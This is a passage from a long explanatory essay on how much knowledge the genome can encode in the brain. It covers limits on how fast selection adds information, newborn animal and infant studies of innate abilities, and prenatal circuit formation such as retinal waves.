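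By contrast, the genome of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with 302 neurons, has more than enough room to record which neurons connect to which. A table with one bit for each ordered pair of neurons would take 302², or about 90,000, bits, and the genome can hold about 200 million.

| | Genome capacity (bits) | List of connections (bits) | List ÷ capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2 × 10⁸ | 9 × 10⁴ | 0.0005 |
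| Human cortex, whole genome | 6.2 × 10⁹ | 10¹⁵ | 160,000 |
| Human cortex, constrained 8.2% only | 5.1 × 10⁸ | 10¹⁵ | 2 million |
| Whole human brain, whole genome | 6.2 × 10⁹ | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 600,000 |

The human genome is only about 30 times as long as the worm's, while the human brain has over 300 million times as many neurons. Zador notes that worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring, as one would expect if the genome fixed every connection. The human genome cannot do this, because it cannot store a table of arbitrary synapses, or any other knowledge whose shortest description is longer than 6.2 billion bits.

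That leaves plenty of room for other things. Suppose the brain has 1,000 types of neuron, and the genome uses eight bits per pair to specify how strongly each type tends to connect to the others. The table takes 8 million bits, or one megabyte. A similar table for 400 brain regions takes 160 kilobytes. Rules for how neurons grow and how synapses change during learning could be shorter still, and the genome could also specify signals that make some experiences rewarding. Even a small amount of prior knowledge can be valuable. In the braking example, 980 bits of correct knowledge replaced most of the practice, and 64 megabytes is roughly half a million times as much.

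### Short rules for large networks

A short rule can wire a network of any size. Shuvaev and colleagues give the example of "connect to your four nearest neighbors", which produces a grid however many neurons there are. Growing neurons can also follow chemical markers on the surfaces of other cells, so a rule about which markers attract each other can guide millions of connections. A genome can also encode one circuit that repeats across a whole brain region.

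In the terms of Solomonoff induction, the genome is a program and the developing embryo is the machine that runs it. The genome can produce only wirings with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to about 6.2 billion bits. Nearly all possible wirings exceed this limit, but nearly all of those are random tangles, which are as irrelevant here as Yudkowsky's patternless problems. The relevant question is whether the useful wirings have short descriptions.

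Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the simple rule of repeating one module could explain much of the retina, but not how a spider can build a web or why a rat that has never met a fox fears its smell. Those abilities need more specific instructions. The researchers' simulations, in which a small network generates the connections of a much larger one, suggest that such instructions can also be compact.

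### Zador and Patel on the same number

Zador uses the size of the genome to help argue that most animal behaviour is innate. He starts by noting that colts walk within hours of birth and spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch. When he wrote, artificial networks needed millions of labelled examples to learn to recognise things in pictures, and young animals don't get such labels. Some undiscovered way of learning from unlabelled experience might be far more efficient, but many animals function well after 100,000 seconds of life, little more than a day. Zador doubts that even the cleverest learning procedure could do so much in that time. He concludes that the animals' brains must come largely pre-wired, and since the genome is too small to list the wiring, it must contain rules for producing it.

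Zador suggests that the small genome may be an advantage. It cannot store every detail of a successful brain, so evolution has to find compact rules, which are more likely to work in new situations. He notes that the areas of the cortex that handle sight and hearing have much the same wiring, so one basic circuit with small variations may serve many purposes. Even Cannell could agree with this part. Zador also notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so ours could have been much larger.

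The argument is most convincing for animals that have little time to learn. Zador calls people an outlier because they spend perhaps more time learning than any other animal, so what is true of most animal behaviour may not be true of most human behaviour. The arithmetic shows that innate behaviour has to come from compact rules, but it doesn't show how much behaviour is innate.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws nearly the opposite lesson in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). He argues that the genome is too small to contain pretrained parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts in training. The genome is about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the largest models take up terabytes. This is his reply to people who say that evolution was our pretraining, so it is unfair to compare a child's experience with a language model's vast training data. He thinks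 evolution more probably found good hyperparameters, which are settings such as a network's size and learning speed, and good loss functions, which define what the network is trying to get better at. The equivalent of training the parameters would then still happen within each lifetime.

His figure of 3 gigabytes counts a whole byte for each letter, but each letter needs only two bits, so the genome is a quarter of that size, which helps his case. The protein-coding share is less relevant, because if 8.2% of the genome is constrained, at least three quarters of the constrained part lies outside the protein-coding genes, and much of that may control how the brain grows. The size comparison is also a little unfair, because a language model's terabytes store a huge number of facts about history, software and celebrities that nobody is born knowing. A genome that gave a child the equivalent of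 pretraining would not need to include them.

Patel is right that evolution did not give us a finished network. But a genome that cannot store a network's parameters may still be able to generate a network that starts out knowing a lot, as the spider's does. Zador and Patel can therefore both use the same number. Their disagreement depends on how well the knowledge people use can be compressed. The expectation that a hidden object still exists might take very few bits. The genome could not carry the layout of a child's home town, however compressed, because no ancestor's survival depended on it.

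Loss functions also make the two positions harder to distinguish. A loss function that makes a baby want to look at faces contains some knowledge about the world, even if the baby has to learn every detail of what a face looks like.

### How fast selection can add information

The genome's capacity sets an upper limit on evolved knowledge, but selection also has to fill it. The lungfish genome is 40 times larger than the human genome, but the extra space wouldn't add knowledge if selection couldn't put useful information there.

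Selection adds information to the genome when some variants leave more offspring than others. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines two parents with 16 children, only two of whom can survive to reproduce if the population stays the same size. Cutting 16 to 2 halves the number three times, which amounts to three bits of selection. He guesses that mammals average about one bit per generation, which is divided among all the genetic variants in the population.

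The argument goes back to Robert Worden's work in 1995. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates his result and defends it. He measures information in bodies and behaviour rather than in DNA. If half a population has blue eyes and half has brown, and later everyone has blue, the species has gained one bit. If each pair of parents has N offspring on average, the long-run gain is less than about

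log₂(N / 2) bits per generation

If each pair has four offspring, selection can add at most one bit of information per generation. The brain must share that bit with the immune system, the limbs and everything else that is evolving, so Worden expects it to gain less than one bit.

Actual gains may be much slower. Worden imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and improves survival by 20%. The chance of all 40 bits arising together is about one in a trillion, so the organ has to evolve in steps. Suppose there are ten steps of four bits, each improving survival by 2%. About one individual in 16 has the right four bits by chance. With a 2% advantage, that type needs about 130 generations to spread to half the population. Ten steps take about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation.

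The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, a genome is a string of G bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation and the fitter half survives. The population gains about one bit per generation if children differ from their parents only by mutation, but it can gain around √G bits if two parents mix their genomes. Among random genomes, the number of good bits varies by an amount proportional to √G, so keeping the fitter half raises the average by a similar amount. Mixing then recreates much of that variation in the next generation, so selection can raise the average again. If G is 10⁸, the gain could be as high as 10,000 bits per generation.

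Worden calls MacKay's model absurd because the effects of real genes don't simply add up. Many chemical processes in a cell need every enzyme in a chain, so the effects of genes at least multiply, and one broken part can ruin the whole process. He also objects that MacKay's measure of information requires somebody to know which bits are good. These are fair criticisms of a model that MacKay himself called crude, but they don't support Worden's own limit, and Worden admits that his proof was not rigorous. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* reports that computer simulations also failed to support Yudkowsky's mathematical argument, which starts from Worden's limit.

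Hledík and colleagues offer a more general treatment. They define information as how far selection shifts the probabilities of evolution's outcomes from what they would be by chance:

D = Σ ψ(u) × log₂(ψ(u) / φ(u))

Here ψ(u) is the probability of outcome *u* with selection, and φ(u) is its probability without selection. If two variants of a gene were equally likely by chance and selection makes one of them certain, D is one bit. If selection only raises that variant's probability from 50% to 67%, D is about 0.09 bits. But these small amounts add up across the many sites in a genome. In one of their simulations, selection maintained an average of 0.088 bits at each of 1,000 sites, or 88 bits in total, with only slight differences in fitness between individuals.

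They prove that the gain per generation is at most

k × N × C

where N is now the size of the population, C measures how unequally its members reproduce, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction or 2 when selection acts on both parents. Worden's limit corresponds roughly to C alone, so the new limit can be higher by a factor of about N. The difference comes from weak selection. If only the carriers of a new variant can reproduce, the variant takes over in a single generation, but most of that selection goes into speeding up the takeover. Weak selection mainly affects whether the variant wins in the end, and it can act on many sites at once.

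The simulation with 1,000 sites also weakens one of Worden's objections to MacKay. Weak selection is still efficient there, even though each good variant *multiplies* an individual's fitness by the same factor. Combinations of changes that are useless until all of them are present remain a difficulty.

The researchers calculate that a population of 10,000 with C at 0.03 could gain 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that would total 600 million bits, about a tenth of the genome's capacity. They think this probably didn't happen, because some selection was probably strong and some would have reversed earlier gains. Their formula gives an upper limit on how much information selection can add, and nobody knows how far below that limit human evolution stayed.

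### What separates people from chimpanzees

How much new brain design people could have depends heavily on which of these limits applies. Scientific American's *Genes Expressed in Brain Evolving at a Medium Pace* dates the split between the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees to between five and eight million years ago. At 20 years per generation, our line has had 250,000 to 400,000 generations since then. Worden assumes, for illustration, that nervous systems gain a tenth of a bit per generation. At that rate, the human line would have gained 25,000 to 40,000 bits of new brain design, or about 3 to 5 kilobytes, which is two or three pages of plain text.

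If the brain had gained a whole bit per generation, the upper figure would be 50 kilobytes. The chimpanzee line also evolved, so the total difference between the two species could be about twice the gain in the human line.

Worden's 2022 paper makes the same kind of comparison over a longer period. Animal brains have had perhaps 100 million generations to evolve, which at a tenth of a bit each gives 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. The human brain has grown rapidly for only about 2 million years. Worden concludes that the design of our brains goes beyond that of other primates by a few percent at most. His own round numbers would give even less, since 100,000 generations at a tenth of a bit is 10,000 bits, or 0.1% of the total. (He gives 2 million years as 10,000 generations, but that would make each generation 200 years long.)

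The limit derived by Hledík and colleagues would allow far more. If a tenth of their 600 bits per generation went to the brain, our line could have gained 2 to 3 megabytes since the split, about 600 times Worden's figure. *No Speed Limit For Evolution* adds that selection can act among sperm, changing the next generation's genes without any organism dying or failing to reproduce. Comparing human and chimpanzee DNA doesn't settle the matter. *Fast-Evolving Human DNA Leads to Bigger-Brained Mice* (Yong, 2015) reports that the two species share between 96% and 99% of their DNA. A 1% difference is 31 million letters, about half of which probably changed in our line. If those changes were spread evenly, about 1.3 million would fall in the constrained 8.2%. The true number should be lower, because selection removes most changes there, but it still leaves room for much more than 5 kilobytes.

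Some evidence suggests that the new design is modest. Scientific American reports that genes active in the brain evolved more slowly in the human line, contrary to some earlier reports. Human and mouse brains have very similar sets of cell types, according to the Allen Institute's *Sped-up evolution may have molded the human brain by slowing neuron growth* (2021). Some stretches of human DNA changed at ten times the expected rate, according to UCSF's *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains* (2025), and researchers have linked these stretches to brain development. But rapid change in a few short stretches may not add much information.

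A small amount of information can also have a large effect. A mutation that let the cells that produce neurons divide three more times could give the brain eight times as many neurons, and might take only a few bits to specify. Yong describes how mice given a fast-evolving piece of human DNA grew bigger brains. Worden thinks human evolution mostly worked like this, by adding more of the same circuits rather than new kinds.

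Worden applies the idea to language. In 2014, Johan Bolhuis, Noam Chomsky and colleagues proposed that the key to human grammar was a single operation, which they call merge, and that it appeared in one rapid event within the last 200,000 years. Worden supposes that merge needed 24 bits of new brain design. In a breeding population of about 10,000, or 2¹³ people, the chance that one person got all 24 bits at once is 2¹³ × 2⁻²⁴, or about 1 in 2,000. He rejects the proposal on this basis, but 1 in 2,000 is far above the one-in-a-billion level at which he says an account can safely be dismissed. There are also about 10,000 generations in 200,000 years, so if each had a new chance, one would expect the event to happen about five times. His calculation does count against any theory in which a large and detailed language system appeared all at once, because each additional bit halves the probability.

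Abilities that people inherited from older ancestors face much weaker limits. Vertebrates appeared about 500 million years ago, and Zador notes that the basic organisation of the neocortex, the most recently evolved part of the cortex, was already in place about 100 million years ago. Evolution had plenty of time to build detailed priors for seeing depth, keeping one's balance or noticing an approaching predator, all of which the teenage driver uses. It had much less time to build priors for language, mathematics and abstract reasoning, so these abilities probably rely mostly on circuits that other primates also have, along with more neurons and a great deal of learning. The older circuits could be either a general inference engine or a collection of special-purpose ones. Humans could also have a few new priors, since even 3 kilobytes is about 25 times as much information as the learner's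 prior knowledge in the braking example.

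## What newborn animals and infants know

If evolution has put knowledge into the genome, some of it should appear in animals that have had almost no chance to learn. Researchers look for it in two main ways. In controlled rearing, an experimenter decides everything an animal sees from birth or hatching, then tests what it can do. Nobody can do this to a human baby, so most research on infants measures looking time, or how long a baby looks at one thing rather than another.

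### Burrows that nobody taught

As Zador reported, mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dug the burrows of their biological parents. *Behavioral genetics and genomics* describes how specific these burrows are. The oldfield mouse digs a long entrance tunnel, a nest chamber, and an escape tunnel that slopes up but stops short of the surface. Its relative the deer mouse digs a small, simple burrow, and the Aztec mouse digs a long one without an escape tunnel. The oldfield mouse lives almost entirely in open country with little cover, so its survival may depend on its burrow.

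*Peromyscus mice as a model for studying natural variation* reports two findings that make it less likely that local soil or some influence in the womb explains the difference between the burrows of oldfield mice and deer mice. Mice bred in laboratories for several generations still dig the burrow that their species digs in the wild. The difference also seems to come from only a few regions of the genome, and these affect separate parts of the burrow's design, such as the length of the entrance tunnel or whether there is an escape tunnel.

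A handful of genetic changes is very little information, even under Worden's strict limit. But the changes modified a way of digging that all these species share, and specifying the whole behaviour from scratch might take far more information. The mouse needs only an urge to dig upwards from the nest and to stop before it reaches daylight, and doesn't have to know anything about predators.

### Chicks that have seen one object

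Recognising an object from a new angle is less like a fixed routine, because the animal has to generalise from what it has seen. Newly hatched chicks suit experiments on this. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* explains that they can walk on their first day and grow up without a parent, so experimenters can control everything they see. Chicks also imprint: they become attached to one of the first things they see and try to stay near it. A chick that recognises the object it imprinted on will go to the screen showing it, so it needs no training for the test.

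Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, report that chicks can learn to recognise the first object of their lives from any viewpoint after seeing only three images of it. The images were 15 degrees apart, so they covered 30 degrees of a full turn. Wood and Wood also found that the chicks' success could not be explained by the new views resembling the old ones in the low-level features that the retina and the first visual area of the brain detect.

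The chicks had to learn what the object looked like, but they already had an inductive bias about how an object's appearance changes as it turns. The no-free-lunch argument implies that a learner without any such bias would have no reason to group a side view with a front view. The experiment doesn't show how specific the bias is. It could be knowledge about solid objects, or part of a learning procedure that would work just as well on sounds. Researchers have begun to compare chicks with artificial networks to find out.

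The bias has limits. In the three experiments of *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, researchers raised each chick with a single virtual object, drawn either with surfaces or only in outline. The chicks learned to recognise the objects with surfaces but not the line drawings, even when the object turned through a full circle. A learner that assumed nothing about its input should have managed both, so the failure suggests that chick vision expects the kind of surfaces that real objects have. (The chicks may also have found the drawings less attractive.)

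Chicks are also a biased choice of animal. They have to follow their mother soon after hatching, so selection favours vision that works almost at once, for the same reason that Zador's species X outcompetes species Y. Human babies can't move around on their own for months. *Parallel development of object recognition* argues that birds and mammals have corresponding brain circuits for processing what they sense, which makes the comparison reasonable, but animals with similar circuits could still start life with different amounts of knowledge.

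### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Monkeys are closer relatives of humans, and two experiments on them seem to disagree. Sugita (2008) raised Japanese macaques for months without letting them see a face. According to *Face processing in animal models*, the monkeys still preferred faces when they first saw some, and they liked human faces as much as monkey faces. After they saw only one kind, their preference narrowed to that kind. They behaved like a Bayesian learner whose broad prior about faces became more specific with evidence.

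Arcaro and colleagues (2017) also raised macaques without letting them see faces, but scanned their brains. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a later review from the same group, the staff wore masks for a year but left their hands and bodies visible. Dividers hid the other monkeys, although the young ones could still hear and smell them. Normally reared monkeys have face domains, patches of the visual cortex that respond more strongly to faces than to other things, but the face-deprived monkeys had none. Their domains for hands, bodies and scenes had formed in the usual places, so the year without faces had not damaged their vision in general.

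The results are compatible if the preference and the domains come from different parts of the brain. A crude innate face detector outside the cortex could draw a young monkey's eyes to faces, and the cortex could then develop face domains from what the monkey looks at. This explanation fits Byrnes's view that specific inborn reactions come from the brainstem, while the cortex learns. Even normally reared monkeys have no face domains at birth. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* reports repeated scans of four infants that lived with their mothers in a room full of other monkeys, and their face domains emerged only over time.

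Zador describes a similar division in the hippocampus, where rats form a map of their surroundings. The map appears the first time pups explore outside the nest, so the tendency to make one is innate, but its contents depend on where the pups have been. He suggests that face recognition also builds on inborn circuits, and that each animal learns particular faces.

But Arcaro and colleagues tracked their monkeys' gaze, and the face-deprived monkeys did not look at faces more than at other things. An innate face detector should have drawn their gaze, as it apparently did for Sugita's monkeys. Species differences may explain some of the conflict. Sugita used Japanese macaques and Arcaro's group used rhesus macaques, which respond differently to the faces of other species, according to *Face processing in animal models*. But that paper also cites a study in which three-week-old rhesus macaques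 that had never seen a face showed evidence of an early, coarse representation of faces.

The rhesus macaques may also have started with a preference for faces and lost it. Controlled rearing can show that an ability doesn't depend on the missing experience if the ability survives deprivation, but when the ability is absent, the animal may never have had it or may have lost it through disuse. After the face-deprived monkeys began seeing faces, their face regions never became as strong as those of other monkeys, so they may have missed a critical period.

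Removing every relevant experience is also hard. A monkey can feel its own face, and its nervous system generates activity before birth. Experience of things other than faces might help too. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained an artificial network on pictures without faces. It still formed a face module, though a less specialised one.

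### Objects and number

Looking-time experiments with infants are much less invasive. A baby sits on a parent's lap while researchers show it pictures or events and time how long it looks. In some experiments, the baby sees two things side by side. In others, it watches the same event repeatedly until it gets bored, then sees two new events, one physically possible and one impossible. If the baby looks longer at the impossible event, researchers usually take this as a sign that it expected something else.

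*Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) describes a classic experiment in which babies watched a screen swing up and backwards like a drawbridge, with a box standing in its path. Once the screen had hidden the box, it either stopped where the box should have been or swung all the way down, as if the box had vanished. They looked longer when it swung all the way down. Spelke takes results like this as evidence that infants have a core system for objects, which represents them as solid and as continuing to exist out of sight.

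In *Newborn infants perceive abstract numbers*, Izard and colleagues (2009) played newborns sequences in which each syllable occurred a fixed number of times, such as 4 or 12, while showing them pictures of 4 or 12 shapes. The babies looked longer at the picture whose number matched the sounds. Sounds and shapes have little in common except how many there are, so this is some of the best evidence that a sense of number exists almost from birth. However, the numbers have to be far apart, and a newborn might connect a lot of sound with a lot of shapes without representing anything as precise as 12.

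These experiments are also hard to interpret because the babies looked longer at the surprising event in one and at the matching picture in the other. Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, cite studies in which newborns looked longer at possible hand movements than at impossible ones, the reverse of what the five-month-olds did with the drawbridge. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, acknowledge that longer looking could mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that their tasks rarely separate these. Infants often shift from preferring the familiar to preferring the new, for reasons that psychologists don't fully understand. A difference in looking time is good evidence that babies can tell two events apart, but much weaker evidence of what they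 think about the events.

McMillan and colleagues belong to ManyBabies, a consortium that has repeated well-known infant experiments in many laboratories since 2015. Its first project, in 67 laboratories, confirmed that babies prefer the high-pitched, melodic speech that many adults use with them. But the recordings were in North American English, and babies growing up with that language had a stronger preference than others, so their experience in the first months had already affected the result.

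Several later projects found no effect, or the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. One of them tested whether infants detect abstract patterns, an ability that would be part of general reasoning. So unreliable measurements are a problem both for people who think babies are good general learners and for people who think babies start with core knowledge.

### Helpers and hinderers

The best-known of these failures concerns whether babies judge how others behave. In an experiment published by Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom in 2007, 6- and 10-month-old babies watched a puppet try and fail to climb a hill. One character pushed the climber up and another pushed it down. When offered both characters, the babies tended to reach for the helper. Some psychologists took this and later findings as evidence for an "innate moral core".

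Critics offered the simpler explanation that babies might like any character they associate with bouncing, since the climber bounced when it reached the top. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, compared this explanation with a social one and concluded that babies' preference depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal. Gaze matters in the social explanation because babies can only see someone as helping if they can tell what the climber wants.

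Other laboratories had trouble getting the result at all. In the original study of a related puppet show about opening a box, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, failed to repeat this in two attempts with different experimenters. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, had detailed advice from Hamlin when they repeated the hill experiment with animated characters. Half of their infants, 16 of 32, reached for the helper.

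ManyBabies then ran a much larger test, with Hamlin among the researchers. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2024) describes the test, which included 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories on five continents. The researchers could use the results of 567 infants, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. Some infants saw the usual show, and others saw the characters push a lifeless object up or down the hill.

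| What the infants saw | Share who chose the character that pushed upwards |
|---|---|
| A climber that tried to get up the hill | 49.34% |
| A lifeless object | 55.85% |

Neither figure differs reliably from the other or from the 50% expected from random choices. If about half of the 567 infants saw the climber, the standard error of the first figure is around 3 percentage points. Even if the true preference were 60%, fewer than one in a thousand experiments would produce a figure that low.

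This removes the most famous evidence for innate social evaluation, but it doesn't prove that babies are indifferent to helping. All 37 laboratories used the same show and had the babies reach for a character. McMillan and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether the hypothesis is wrong, the procedure was at fault, or the COVID-19 pandemic somehow affected the result. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026), 11-month-olds looked more at helpers. The paper suggests that looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching, and that its story about a ball may work better than the hill story. Both explanations are plausible, but 11-month-olds have also had plenty of time to learn about people.

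In Geraci and colleagues' experiments, five-day-old newborns watched two looping videos of grey balls, shown side by side, in two trials of up to a minute each. In the helping video, one ball tried to move up a slope and another pushed it to the top. In the hindering video, the other ball pushed it to the bottom. The newborns looked at helping for an average of 45.6 seconds and at hindering for 30.1, and 14 of 18 looked longer at helping. When the ball on the slope was inert, so that pushing it neither helped nor hindered it, only 6 of 18 looked longer at the upward push. A second group of 18 newborns watched the helping and hindering videos, and again 14 preferred helping. In a simpler experiment, 14 of 18 preferred a ball that approached another to one that avoided it.

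A result of 28 out of 36 for helping is hard to attribute to chance, and the person who measured how long the babies looked did not know which videos they were watching. But in the first helping experiment, the whole preference came from the first trial, and in that trial newborns who saw the inert ball looked longer at the *downward* push. The second experiment had no inert-ball group because the lead researcher was changing universities and lost access to newborns.

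The babies may also have been responding to something simpler than kindness. A helper pushes the other ball the way it was already moving, and a hinderer reverses it, so a preference for movements that line up would be enough to explain the result. The comparison group can't rule this out, because an inert ball has no movement of its own to line up with. Geraci and colleagues themselves raise a similar explanation for the behaviour of older infants. The babies could also have learned the preference, since five days include dozens of feeds that each begin when somebody approaches, though being fed is very different from watching grey balls on a slope.

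If newborns do have this preference, it is odd that hundreds of older babies didn't reach for the helper, though the hill show may have confused them. For now, the evidence is stronger for narrower social priors. Geraci and colleagues list earlier studies in which newborns preferred faces to scrambled faces, a direct gaze to an averted one, and the movement of living things to scrambled movement. These priors could direct a baby's attention to people, from whom it could learn what helping is.

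### Brain scans at two months

Looking times measure only what babies do with their eyes, so some researchers have started to scan babies' brains while they are awake. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned 130 infants at about two months old and got usable picture-viewing data from 101. Many came back at nine months. The infants saw three pictures of each of 12 kinds of thing, including cats, trees and shopping carts.

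For every pair of pictures, the researchers measured how similar the patterns of brain activity were. If a region responds to two different cats more similarly than to a cat and a tree, it carries some information about categories. The high-level visual cortex on the underside of the brain already did this at two months, and also separated animals from other things. This was still true after the researchers allowed for the size, colour, elongation and compactness of the pictured things. The match between the region's activity and a simple division between animals and other things was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults, where 1 would be a perfect match. In looking-time studies, babies are not sensitive to this division until about 10 months.

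The region may be responding to what animals look like rather than to the idea of a living thing. Four simple features can't capture everything animals share visually, such as eyes, curves and fur. One of the 12 kinds of thing was a rubber duck, and in every age group, including adults, the brain patterns for it resembled those for animals.

The scans also count against the simple view that vision develops one processing stage at a time. At two months, the more advanced region had already started to distinguish categories, but an area from an earlier stage of processing had not. This area, on the side of the brain, responds to objects in adults. In the infants it showed no consistent pattern, even though its signal was clear enough.

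These results don't show whether the infants were born with the categories. The infants were 2.4 months old on average, and a baby that age who is awake for eight hours a day has had about 580 hours to look around. Some were as old as 4.7 months, and the researchers counted age from the due date, so babies born early had been seeing for even longer. O'Doherty and colleagues found similar results when they analysed only the babies born at full term. They also found that artificial networks trained on pictures matched the infants' brains better than untrained networks did. Learning from images could therefore produce patterns like these, but evolution could have produced them too.

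O'Doherty and colleagues leave the question open, but they doubt that experience explains everything, because two-month-olds still have blurred vision and poor colour vision. They suggest that the region may begin with a general ability to separate categories, which would make it much easier to learn the particular things in a baby's surroundings. Scans of newborns could test this, because a five-day-old has spent at most a few dozen hours looking at things.

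### Whether adult thinking builds on these abilities

Spelke's hypothesis also requires that people's later knowledge builds on what they knew as infants. For example, an innate sense of number might be the foundation of arithmetic, or children might learn arithmetic largely without it. An experiment on babies of a single age can't show which is true.

Few studies have followed the same children as they grow, and their results are hard to interpret. A follow-up to the first ManyBabies project found no evidence that babies with a stronger preference for infant-directed speech later had larger vocabularies. But individual babies' preferences were not very consistent from one test to the next, so a real connection could have gone undetected. O'Doherty and colleagues found no evidence that an infant's brain patterns at two months resembled the same infant's patterns at nine months more than other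 infants' patterns.

Evidence from adults doesn't show whether the brain's face regions are innate. Zador notes that people who lose a particular face-processing area of the cortex have lasting trouble with faces, so adults depend on that area. But the macaques that grew up among masked people had no such regions after a year, and their face regions stayed weaker than normal even once they had seen faces. An adult may therefore depend on an area that could not have developed normally if that person had not seen faces as a child.

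## How much of the brain is wired before experience

The macaques that grew up without seeing faces could still see other things. The main pathways from their eyes to the visual cortex had formed before birth. Two processes can build such pathways without sensory input. Growing neurons follow chemical signals, and the young nervous system then generates its own electrical activity, which adjusts the connections. The genome controls the chemical signals fairly directly. Adjusting connections through activity is a kind of learning, although the data come from the animal's own body.

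### Chemical signals

A neuron reaches distant cells by growing an axon, a long fibre that carries its output. The axon's tip has receptors for certain chemicals and turns towards some of them and away from others. Gradients of these chemicals can map the retina onto the brain. Retinal cells carry increasing amounts of a receptor from one side of the retina to the other, and cells in the target area carry a matching gradient of the chemical it detects. Each axon settles where the level of the chemical suits its own level of receptor, so neighbouring points in the eye connect to neighbouring points in the brain. A few genes can therefore roughly position the million or so axons that leave each human eye.

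In the 1940s, the neurobiologist Roger Sperry cut the optic nerves of frogs, which can regrow them, and turned the eyes upside down. The axons grew back to their old targets. The frogs then struck downwards at flies above them, and practice never corrected the mistake.

Much of the brain's anatomy can form without any signals passing between neurons. *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity* (Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert, 2024) cites an experiment on mouse embryos with a mutation that stopped their neurons from releasing the chemicals that carry signals across synapses. The embryos' brains looked normal, from the overall shape down to the finest structures. But the mutation kills mice at birth, so nobody could test whether the circuits worked.

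### Retinal waves

A mouse's eyes open about two weeks after birth, but its retinas start sending signals to the brain a few days before birth. Bursts of firing called retinal waves spread from cell to cell. *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves* describes three stages, each with its own mechanism. In the first week after birth, a wave crosses a large part of the retina about once a minute. From around the tenth day, the waves travel faster.

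Because neighbouring cells fire at nearly the same time, the waves carry information about which cells are neighbours. By strengthening their connections to axons that fire together and weakening the rest, brain cells can sharpen the rough map that the chemicals laid out. *An Evolutionarily Conserved Mechanism for Activity-Dependent Visual Circuit Development* describes recordings from live mice in which waves in the retina produced matching waves in the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that responds to what the animal sees. *Rules for Shaping Neural Connections in the Developing Brain* suggests that the waves evolved as a substitute for sight in animals that develop inside a womb or a shell. Young fish and frogs, by contrast, can see while their circuits are still forming.

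The waves may even prepare the brain for the motion it will see. In 2021, researchers found that between the eighth and eleventh days after birth, waves in mice tend to travel from the ear side of the retina to the nose side, the same direction the scene moves across the retinas when a mouse runs forwards. An asymmetry in the retina's wiring causes this tendency, through some of the same cells that detect motion in adults. After interfering with the waves' direction, the researchers concluded that the waves help set up the brain's circuits for detecting motion. Williams, in *Retinal Activity Prepares Blind Newborn Mice for Vision*, quotes David Berson, a vision researcher who did not take part, as saying that evolution has built a visual system that can simulate the activity it will see later.

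Retinal waves are one way to turn a small amount of genetic information into a useful prior. They play the role of the imaginary flips that one of the learners in Yudkowsky's coin-flip example started with, except that the waves are real signals. The genome has to specify only the asymmetry, and the brain's ordinary learning rules can build the prior from the waves.

Simulated retinal waves can also prepare artificial networks for vision. *ReWaRD* describes image-recognition networks that were trained on pictures of these waves before any photographs. They developed features that closely matched those of the human primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process input from the eyes. This pretraining improved their later performance about as much as one of the best existing methods. However, the networks were convolutional, so they already had a prior suited to images.

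It is less clear how much real animals depend on the waves. *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity on the development of direction* reports on mice that lacked a receptor needed for the waves of the first week. The retinal cells that normally detect horizontal motion were present and responded to light, but they had almost no preference for one direction over another. The later waves in these mice still had their usual directional bias, so this bias was not enough to tune the retina. In normal mice, growing up without visual experience had little effect on the cells' directional preferences.

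*The Wiring of Developing Sensory Circuits* cites a conflicting experiment. Between the sixth and twelfth days, researchers injected the eyes of mice with drugs that interfere with retinal signalling, and the retina's direction preferences still developed normally. Both results could be right if the important waves come before the sixth day. The mutation could also have had effects unrelated to the waves, because the mutant mice lacked the receptor throughout their lives.

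Other features don't seem to need the waves. Some retinal cells respond best to edges at a particular angle, and according to *Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map*, neither waves nor vision organises these preferences.

Some neuroscientists propose that spontaneous activity is a Bayesian prior in a more literal sense, with each pattern occurring about as often as the brain expects to see what that pattern represents. If so, spontaneous activity should become more like the brain's responses to real sights as an animal gains experience. Recordings from 16 neurons in ferrets fit this prediction, but *Spontaneous and evoked activity patterns diverge over development* reports the opposite in zebrafish larvae.

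### Zebrafish that grew up without neural activity

Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert tested whether a working circuit could form without visual experience or spontaneous firing. They used a behaviour that keeps a young zebrafish from drifting away in a stream. When the whole scene moves to one side, the fish turns and swims the same way. This response requires several brain areas, which detect the direction of motion, add up the evidence over a few seconds and trigger a turn.

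Fish kept in complete darkness until they were tested at six days old made 94.9% of their turns in the correct direction, compared with 96.7% for normal fish. They were already at 94% on the first trial, so they had not learned the response during the test. This rules out visual experience as the source of the ability, but not the days of swimming and neural activity before the test.

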